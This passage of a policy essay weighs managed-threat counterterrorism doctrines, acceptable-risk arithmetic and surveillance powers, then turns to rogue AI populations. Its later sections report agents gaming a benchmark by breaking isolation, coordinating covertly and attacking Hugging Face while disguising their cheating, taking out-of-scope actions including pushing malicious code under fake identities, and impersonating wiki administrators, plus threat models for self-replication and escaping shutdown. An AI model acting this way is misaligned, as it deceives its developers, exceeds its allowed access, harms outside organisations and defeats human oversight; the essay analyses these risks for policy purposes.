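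CONTEST comes close to a managed-threat doctrine because it has no end point and the government openly expects some attacks. The Home Office also said in 2023 that suppressing the most serious terrorist threats had let it move resources to other dangers. But CONTEST doesn't set a tolerable number of deaths, and the police still try to stop every plot they find.

### Mueller and Stewart's calculation

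In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart proposed a way to quantify acceptable risk. They first compared the yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack with the thresholds that regulators use for hazards such as chemicals and nuclear power. Regulators generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. Between the two, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much it would cost to reduce.

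Mueller and Stewart estimate that an American's annual risk of dying from terrorism was about 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is well below the acceptable limit of 1 in a million. In Northern Ireland, that limit would have meant one or two deaths a year, and the actual number was always much higher.

Officials sometimes make similar comparisons. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation noted in a speech that the last terrorist attack to kill several people in Great Britain was in 2020, whereas 21 teenagers died in homicides unrelated to terrorism in London in 2023 alone (*CONTEST in 2024*, 2024).

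The second step is to ask how many attacks a security measure must deal with to pay for itself. If the measure costs *C* a year, an attack would cause a loss of *L*, and the measure averts a fraction *r* of that loss, the break-even number of attacks a year is

N = C/(L × r).

Mueller and Stewart estimated that by about 2010 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before September 2001. They assumed that the older measures already averted half of the losses from terrorism and that the new spending averted another 45 percent, which they considered generous. For an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing in 2010, they assumed a loss of $100 million, of which the new spending would avert $45 million. The extra spending would therefore break even only if, without any security, terrorists would carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four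 a day.

Whether counterterrorism spending pays for itself depends heavily on the size of the attacks it prevents. If each attack would have caused $200 billion in losses, roughly the cost of 11 September, the spending would have to prevent one every 14 months to break even.

The break-even number also depends on which losses are counted. The Home Office puts the direct cost of the five British attacks of 2017 at up to £172 million, but cites a RAND Europe estimate that they may have reduced national output by up to £3.4 billion, about twenty times as much. If the same ratio applied to the Times Square example, the break-even number would fall from 1,667 to about 80 attacks a year. That is still far more than the United States has faced, so the conclusion about small attacks is fairly robust.

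### Objections to the arithmetic

Terrorists, unlike chemical leaks, can switch to less protected targets. Recorded attacks are also those that happened despite existing security, so a low death toll doesn't prove that security is unnecessary. A government that cut security because attacks were rare might see more of them. But this switching weakens the case for many protective measures, since guards who divert an attacker from an airport to a concert hall prevent much less than the full loss from an attack.

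Past attacks are a poor guide to risk when much of the danger comes from rare, very large ones. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that deaths per attack roughly follow a power law, in which an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Suppose this holds for all attacks that kill at least ten people. Only about 1 in 630 would kill 1,000 or more, but those attacks would cause 16 percent of all expected deaths. A record of 200 attacks has a 73 percent chance of including none that large, and its average number of deaths per attack would then usually be too low.

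The threshold test can fail badly if it relies on years without a catastrophic attack, as it would have in Israel. Deaths on the Israeli side in the four large Gaza operations from 2008 to 2021 amounted to a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, which a regulator might have called acceptable. The 7 October attack then killed about 1 in 8,000 of the population in one day. Mueller and Stewart's data did include the worst attack in American history, but their method still can't estimate the chance of an attack unlike any in the record.

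An attack can also damage trust in the state's ability to protect people, which road accidents rarely do. Northern Ireland is the best evidence for this objection. Bennett found that the army failed to convince either Catholics or Protestants that it was there to protect them, and that this mattered because some people turned to the IRA for defence. A killing could therefore strengthen armed groups, a harm that is left out if only deaths and property damage are counted.

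The calculation is still useful for deciding whether to buy another scanner, but these objections make it much less useful for deciding whether to leave a hostile group with the means to kill a thousand people.

### What people tolerate, and how fear fades

People's views of terrorism risk don't follow the odds closely. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for insurance on a flight. On average, people would pay $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, but $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Naming a vivid cause of death seems to have made the insurance more attractive even though it covered less.

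*Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman 2019), a survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 risks, gives reasons to doubt that better information would make people more tolerant of terrorism risk. Respondents ranked the risks by deaths quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality. Their policy priorities depended more on whether they thought the victims deserved protection and whether they thought preventing the harm was the government's job. Someone can know that terrorism kills few people and still think the state has a special duty to stop murder.

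The public's special concern about terrorism has limits. In *Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Viscusi (2009) asked a national sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different kinds of death. They valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural disaster death, but about as much as preventing a traffic death. If voters' priorities followed these answers, governments would spend a similar amount per life saved on counterterrorism and road safety.

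Fear rises sharply after an attack and then fades, though not completely. In surveys by Rubin and colleagues, 31 percent of Londoners reported substantial stress shortly after the July 2005 bombings, and 11 percent did so seven months later. The share who said they were travelling less, or intended to, fell from 32 to 19 percent. In the United States, about 59 percent of people told Gallup in October 2001 that they worried about themselves or a family member becoming a victim of terrorism. That figure fell to the mid-thirties by late November, but was about half in December 2015, after the San Bernardino shooting.

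Even short-lived fear of terrorism can cause deaths. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 2001 because people drove instead of flying. A government that helps people stay calm therefore reduces both the harm from an attack and the political pressure that follows it.

People can also get used to a fairly high level of violence. The political theorist Robert Goodin cites a 1978 survey in which 60 percent of Americans and 30 percent of British people called terrorism a very serious threat, although it killed more than 80 people in the United Kingdom that year and none in the United States. The lower British figure probably reflects distance as much as habit, since most of the British respondents would have lived far from Belfast. In 2023, the Home Office reported that a significant majority of people felt safe from terrorism.

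### Blame for attacks and blame for waste

Suppose a security measure costs £100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £400 million attack from 10 to 5 percent. It prevents an average of £20 million in losses a year, so it wastes £80 million. Over five years, it reduces the chance of at least one attack from 41 to 23 percent. Few voters will ever hear about the wasted money, but if a minister rejects the measure and an attack follows, an inquiry may find the rejected proposal. A minister who buys the measure can say after an attack that the government acted on official advice.

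This gives leaders a reason to overspend, but voters don't automatically punish them for an attack. President Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent in the weeks after 11 September. Holman, Merolla and Zechmeister (2022) found that British Prime Minister Theresa May's ratings fell after the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017. Spain's governing party blamed the Basque group ETA for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which jihadists had carried out, and lost an election three days after the attack. Voters may have punished the party more for how it handled the facts than for failing to prevent the attack.

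Leaders also get little credit for prevention before an attack. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If voters treat terrorism similarly, governments will do too much about the most recent kind of attack and too little about less visible dangers. The inquiry into the Manchester bombing made more than 150 recommendations, and the government promised new security requirements for public venues. Some of these changes may well be worth their cost, but governments rarely have as much incentive to look for measures they could drop.

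A government that expects attacks therefore has to prepare the public for them. Britain does this partly by publishing a threat level, which was "severe" in September 2026, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). "Severe" means an attack is highly likely. That October, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, also warned in a public speech of a growing threat from right-wing extremists, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. Such warnings make an attack look less like a broken promise. Because they also protect officials from blame, officials are tempted to keep the level high even when it gives the public little information.

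Preparing the public will probably help most with attacks like the ones people already know. After a much larger attack, a government may have to abandon the doctrine, as Israel did after 7 October. So the expected loss from tolerating a group should include the war or crackdown that its worst attack would set off. The $200 billion figure for 11 September leaves that out.

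## What permanent threat management costs in surveillance and liberty

A government that warns the public to expect more attacks has a lasting reason to keep exceptional powers. When a war ends, opponents of wartime measures can argue that they are no longer needed. A managed-threat doctrine treats the danger as permanent, so there is no obvious moment to stop searching homes without a judge's approval or restricting unconvicted suspects.

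Even a fairly sensible rule for ending such powers could keep them in force for a very long time. Suppose a parliament promises to repeal a power after *T* years without an attack, and attacks happen at random, *a* times a year on average. The expected wait is

(e^(a × T) − 1)/a.

If *T* is five years and there is one attack every four years on average, the wait averages ten years. If the rule also counts small attacks, bringing the total to one a year on average, the wait averages 147 years.

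The United States, France and Britain have all given up some of the powers they adopted after 2001, usually because of a leak, a court ruling or a political quarrel. But some of those powers came back as permanent ones.

### American telephone records

In late 2001 the US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act and orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion about one number could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If everyone has 100 contacts and none overlap, that search covers more than a million numbers.

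Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and the government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined it. The board could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records had made a "concrete difference" to an investigation (PCLOB, 2014). In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. They provided extra leads on known suspects, but these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

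The NSA's bulk collection of phone records reduced the privacy of almost everyone in the United States with a phone, and the agency kept the records for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no deliberate abuse, but expected journalists' sources and members of advocacy groups to become more reluctant to make calls. It also concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act gave the programme no adequate legal basis.

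Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those for particular numbers and their contacts. Setzer (2020) recounts in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the revised program led to only one significant investigation in four years. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because of compliance problems, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. Landau and Lubin (2020) explain that by then terrorists had moved from phone calls and texts to internet services. The United States withdrew the power only after about 18 years, when it had little remaining value to the NSA.

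### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The agencies chose the targets, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general rules once a year. When a target wrote to an American, the agencies collected the message, and the FBI could later search the collected messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant.

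| Year | Foreign targets | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The worst documented misuse came before these years. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for racial justice protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then tightened its procedures, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in 2024. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), supporters and critics still disagree about what the figures show. A 94 percent fall in searches without a publicly known disaster suggests that most of the searches weren't essential. But the public wouldn't necessarily hear about a missed lead, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency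 Report* (2026) attributes part of the fall to caution by individual staff.

The evidence of benefit is much better for Section 702 than for the phone records. In a separate 2014 report, the oversight board counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The government's more recent evidence is mainly the share of intelligence reports to which the programme contributed. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, for example, puts that share at 77 percent for the FBI's technical reporting on Russia. Such figures show that analysts rely heavily on the programme, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks it prevents.

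In 2024, Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects permitted under Section 702 and barred the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of ordinary crimes, except in emergencies or to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court cases. The court approved collection on drug trafficking in April 2025. Searches under the disclosure exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. The addition of drug trafficking shows how easily a legislature can give an existing surveillance system a new purpose. Monitoring computing power for rogue AI would carry the same risk.

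A warrant requirement for searches about Americans is more practical than it was in 2022, because the FBI now makes about 20 such searches a day, down from more than 300. It would still be a large change for the court, whose individual orders covered only 606 targets in 2025. It also wouldn't protect foreigners, whom the programme targets.

### What happened when Section 702 expired

The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A five-year renewal and an 18-month one both failed in the House of Representatives, so Congress extended it to 30 April, according to Michigan Public (2026). Congress then extended it again to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed.

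This had little to do with the level of danger. Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The older disagreement over warrants had already made renewal difficult.

Collection continued anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, almost eleven months after the original expiry date. Two senior Republican senators also suggested that the president could fill any later gap by executive order.

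The lapse still gave reformers leverage. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law before a new Congress arrives because he expects its members to change it substantially. More than 25 civil society groups oppose attaching renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress still hadn't settled the question in mid-November (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

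### France's two-year emergency

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Police could now search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their home towns and make them report to a police station up to three times a day.

By late 2016 more than 4,000 searches had led to about 20 investigations for terrorist conspiracy. Police also found hundreds of weapons. The interior minister later said that authorities had foiled 32 attacks during the emergency, but ordinary investigations continued throughout, so it's unclear how many of those attacks could have been foiled without the special powers.

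Most of the benefit seems to have come early, while the searches were still a surprise. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led parliament's monitoring of France's state of emergency, said in January 2016 that its main value was probably already in the past, but it lasted another 21 months. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that he would let it end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament responded by extending the emergency, even though its powers had not prevented the attack.

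The searches and house arrests fell mostly on Muslims, according to Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The government also used the powers against people with no link to terrorism, putting about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest during the 2015 Paris climate conference. Amnesty later counted 639 orders keeping individuals away from protests, 574 of which concerned demonstrations against a labour law.

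The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new law replaced several of its powers with milder versions. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones, but home searches now needed a judge's approval and a link to terrorism. Police carried out fewer than 100 such searches in the first year. Parliament had set the main measures to expire at the end of 2020, but it extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

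### British restrictions without trial

From 2001 Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it couldn't deport them. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that this was discriminatory, because British suspects who posed the same danger remained free. The government responded in 2005 with control orders, which could apply to British citizens too. A control order could impose a curfew of up to 16 hours a day, an electronic tag, limits on visitors and a forced move to another town. The suspect often saw only a summary of the evidence.

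Ministers imposed control orders on 52 people in six years. The orders probably made it harder for some of them to plan attacks, but seven absconded. The orders also did little to produce the evidence needed for a trial, because a person who knows the police are watching is unlikely to discuss a plot.

A new government replaced control orders in 2011 with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which had a two-year limit and no forced relocation. Parliament brought relocation back in 2015 and raised the limit to five years in 2021. In 2023 it created similar restrictions for people suspected of working for hostile states. The legal powers have expanded much more than their use, and the number of terrorism suspects under these measures has usually been below ten.

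### Prevent

Prevent is the part of Britain's CONTEST strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015 schools, hospitals and councils have had a legal duty to help, which includes referring people who may be at risk. The programme received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, a record at the time. More than a third of the people referred were aged 11 to 15, and 56 percent of referrals involved no identified ideology. About one in six referrals overall led to support through Channel, a voluntary mentoring scheme.

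The government credits Prevent with turning thousands of people away from terrorism, but nobody knows how many of them would have attacked anyone. Suppose ten of 8,778 people assessed would carry out an attack, and assessors judge both dangerous and harmless people correctly 95 percent of the time, which is surely more accurate than Prevent's assessors are. They would flag nine or ten of the future attackers and about 438 harmless people.

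William Shawcross's independent review in 2023 concluded that Prevent paid too little attention to Islamist extremism, which accounted for about 80 percent of counterterrorism police investigations but only 22 percent of Prevent referrals. Several human rights and Muslim groups had boycotted the review because they doubted Shawcross's impartiality. In 2025 David Anderson examined the cases of two people who had killed after being referred to Prevent, and found that officials had closed both cases too early. One of the two, Axel Rudakubana, had been referred three times as a teenager before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. Anderson recommended that Prevent keep accepting people who are fascinated by violence but have no clear ideology. That may be sensible, since no other service reliably takes them, but it makes a counterterrorism programme responsible for a much wider group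 of troubled children.

### When lost trust means lost intelligence

Police rely on people who know a suspect to come forward. In 2014, the think tank New America examined 225 terrorism cases in the United States. Tips from families or communities had started about 18 percent of the investigations, Section 702 surveillance about 4 percent, and the bulk collection of phone records at most 2 percent. On these figures, a policy that drove away a quarter of those tips would lose about as many cases as Section 702 started. Public records may miss some secret surveillance, but the comparison suggests that trust has considerable intelligence value.

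Some evidence suggests that heavy-handed measures reduce cooperation. In a 2010 study, Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq surveyed 300 Muslim Americans in New York and found that those who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to help them. The survey measured what people said they would do, not whether they later called the police.

In Birmingham, police used counterterrorism money to install about 200 cameras around two largely Muslim areas and presented them mainly as a measure against ordinary crime. After residents discovered the purpose in 2010, an official review found that the scheme had seriously damaged trust. The police apologised and removed the cameras.

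Visible, selective measures probably do more to discourage people from going to the police. Section 702 surveillance may do little to deter a parent from calling the police about a son. A referral from his school, or a search of the family's home that finds nothing, is more likely to deter that call.

### The case for steady powers

Defenders of permanent powers can argue that the alternatives are worse. Britain interned nearly 2,000 people without trial in Northern Ireland between 1971 and 1975, most of them Catholics, and El Salvador has arrested more than 93,000 since 2022. Control orders, by contrast, affected 52 people. France carried out far fewer searches under its permanent law than under its state of emergency, and the permanent law gave judges a larger role.

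This argument is strong when the likely alternative is mass detention or war, but often the alternative is ordinary police work and criminal trials. Permanent powers also don't reliably prevent states of emergency. France declared one after the Paris attacks, even though it had passed a broad surveillance law less than four months before them. A mild measure can affect more people in total than a harsh one if it covers a whole population for decades, as the collection of phone records did.

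### Expiry dates, courts, reviewers and figures

Expiry dates work best when legislators know what they are renewing and are willing to refuse. The secret court renewed the phone records programme about every 90 days for years. Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215, even though many members didn't know the NSA was using it to collect these records. Britain's Parliament renewed control orders every year until a new government replaced them. The 2026 lapse of Section 702 shows that a legislature can refuse, but also that an expiry date needs to cover existing court orders to stop surveillance promptly.

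Courts have limited the government's powers more when someone argued against the government. Britain's highest court ended the detention of foreign suspects after hearing from their lawyers, and later required the government to give people under control orders enough information to answer the case against them. The American court that approved the phone records programme originally heard only from government lawyers. It did not publish an explanation of why the programme was legal until August 2013, seven years after first approving it and two months after Snowden's leak.

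Independent reviewers can see secret evidence that the public can't, which is how the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board discovered that the bulk collection of phone records had achieved so little. But they can only advise, and they need protection from the government they review. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

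Published figures are easy to produce and can reveal a problem early, as the count of FBI searches did. They are less useful when officials choose what to count. The US government publishes the number of Section 702 targets every year, but it has never estimated how many Americans' messages it collects along with the targets' messages. Congress is therefore debating a warrant rule without knowing how many people the rule would protect.

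## Rogue AI populations: the threat model and the incidents so far

A rogue AI population would consist of AI agents that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control, whereas the adversaries in the earlier cases were people or software that people operated. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out a long task without a person approving each step. Criminals already use agents in their attacks, but people operate those agents. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue population, but agents under test at leading AI companies have attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack.

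### What a rogue population would need

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. A rogue population would need either a copy of the weights or continued access to a model that someone else runs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the other requirements as earning money, acquiring computing power, maintaining copies on new systems and adapting to security measures.

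An agent that can copy itself isn't necessarily self-sustaining, because somebody has to pay for the computers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running one copy costs $1,000 a month and each copy earns $1,200. If the surplus pays for more copies, the population grows by 20 percent a month, or about ninefold in a year. If each copy earns only $900, the population shrinks by 10 percent a month. Even the profitable population shrinks if people shut down more than a sixth of its copies every month. Agents could also use computers without paying, but the owners might notice.

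METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model for rogue replication in November 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, draws on METR's work to describe systems that might acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. It adds that such systems wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since some might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm.

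How long a population could survive is therefore a different question from how much harm it could do. A larger population could do more work, but investigators would also have more payments, hardware and network traffic to find. Agents might find it easier to make money from crime than to buy large amounts of computing power without attracting attention. If so, small populations could be hard to eliminate, while large ones would be easier to prevent.

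In August 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged that models were still well short of the skill needed to replicate autonomously. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the estimated threshold was tasks that take weeks. That gap has probably narrowed a great deal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that openly available models copied themselves between machines in controlled tests. It also cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks models can complete at that success rate doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would have reached about 37 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026, and would reach a month's work after about two more doublings.

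### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Much of the public argument about rogue AI mixes events that have happened with events that haven't. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types.

| Type | Meaning | Known cases by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Entering a computer system without permission | Yes |
| Breaking out | Getting out of the environment meant to contain the agent | Yes |
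| Full escape | Continuing to run beyond the developer's reach | None |
| Infiltration | Working against an organisation from inside it | None |

Breaking in is the most familiar type, since human criminals do it every day. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage worldwide each year, but considers it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses.

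The difference between breaking out and full escape matters more here. An agent that breaks out of a test can send commands to computers all over the world, but the model still runs on the developer's machines, so the agent stops if the developer ends the run. After a full escape, the model would run on machines the developer doesn't control, and the developer could no longer stop it this way.

METR studied a related danger inside AI companies that it calls a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A company that investigated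 seriously could therefore probably have found and stopped one.

METR was judging what agents could do, and did not report that any had done it. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR admits that it had a fairly high bar for contesting what they wanted removed. The finding is also becoming outdated, since METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

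### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

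METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main reason the agents gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked, although the motive assumed in early accounts was to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

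The agents were well organised. One sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agent that started the main message board passed its work to a later agent with the same task. Colombian trafficking groups survived the loss of their leaders in a similar way, because the groups' knowledge outlasted the people who first had it.

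However, the group grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, not because it copied itself. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out and broke in, but they depended on OpenAI for all their computing and never fully escaped.

OpenAI could have stopped the attack but didn't know that its agents were carrying it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and couldn't at first explain who was behind them.

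Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model the investigators named, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The investigators' figures exclude both because they were outside the scope agreed with OpenAI.

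### Other incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, so they didn't have to break out to get online. Scientific American reports that agents took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

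AISI published the exact instructions it gave the agents. After reading them, security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. This makes the behaviour easier to explain but not much safer, because nobody can write instructions that rule out every harmful shortcut. One agent also left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so ending a run does not necessarily remove everything it produced.

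Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which its models had started hacking real organisations, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. In another incident, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

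IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by a security think tank, raises the possibility that so many cases appeared in one summer because several companies' models had become capable enough to do this at about the same time. But people had also started looking for such cases. Anthropic found its three by reviewing old tests, and other cases may have gone unnoticed before the attack on Hugging Face gave companies a reason to check.

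### The case against the word "rogue"

Several experts think "rogue" is a misleading description of badly supervised software. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and calls the security around them extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence. Techdirt objects that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues.

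Tests with ExploitGym had already shown that agents often attacked a different flaw from the one they were given, even though the suggested attack is almost always the right choice. Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable, not that a hostile intelligence is at work.

The sceptics are probably right about motives. METR found evidence that the agents were trying to get a passing score, but nothing to suggest that they wanted freedom or had a grievance against Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits only in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended.

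But negligence explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. A threat model for rogue populations also doesn't depend on motive, because agents that kept themselves running to finish an abandoned task could be as hard to stop as agents with ambitions of their own. If the sceptical reading is right, the danger is more likely to come from companies that test powerful agents carelessly than from machines that plot against people.

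### Who can switch the agents off

An agent that relies on a company's hosted model sends every request to that company's computers, and the company can refuse to answer. The developer has no such control if the agent runs its own copy of the weights.

| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| On the computers of a company that hosts the model | That company | Which accounts or test runs the agents are using |
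| On rented computers, from a separate copy of the weights | The company that rents out the computers | Which customers' machines the agents are using |
| On other computers, from a separate copy of the weights | The computers' owners or the police | Where every copy is |

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes the second case in the ABC News article. He says that if an agent moved to a cloud provider, "there's no one to turn you off", because whoever is paying for the computers might not know the agent is there. That lack of awareness is quite believable, given that OpenAI failed to notice its own agents. But "no one" is a little too strong, because the cloud provider could still turn the agent off.

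The last case is the hardest because a government could shut down every copy it knew about and still not know whether others remained. *The Closing Window* argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors. If only a few people had obtained the weights, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that no other copies existed would be extremely difficult.

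Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Some experts consider this far-fetched. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in late October that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, and describes the threat as less new than it seems.

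Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical on 9 October. The lack of any known case since then is only moderately reassuring. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did, but agents running their own weights elsewhere would leave no such records with a developer. Someone would probably have noticed a large population by now from the money and computing power it used, but a small one, on a few machines whose owners weren't paying attention, would be much harder to rule out.

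## Whether managed-threat doctrines could work against rogue AI

If a few rogue AI agents escaped to machines whose owners weren't paying attention, a government that couldn't find every copy would have to decide how many it could tolerate. Keeping the population at that level would depend on the same four conditions as in Gaza or a drug market. Defenders would have to observe the population's capacity, act faster than it regrew, absorb its worst attack and sustain the effort indefinitely. Nobody has tried this because there is no known population of rogue agents, so the evidence comes from company tests, the incidents of 2026, tabletop exercises and calculations.

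### Copies instead of recruits

| Difference from a human group | Effect on suppression | Observed or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| New members are copies and need no recruiting or training | Harder | Observed in controlled tests only |
| Agents can share a new skill at once | Harder | Partly observed in the Hugging Face attack |
| Agents don't tire or lose heart | Harder | Conjecture over months or years |
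| Threats may not deter them | Harder | Conjecture |
| No leader's loss matters much | Harder | Partly observed, when a later agent took over the main message board |
| Abilities may rise | Harder | Observed for models in general, conjecture for a rogue population |
| Agents need chips, power and usually payment | Easier | Observed |
| Identical copies share weaknesses | Easier | Conjecture for escaped agents |
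| No aggrieved population shelters them | Easier | Conjecture |
| Defenders can use AI too | Easier | Observed inside companies, untested against escaped agents |

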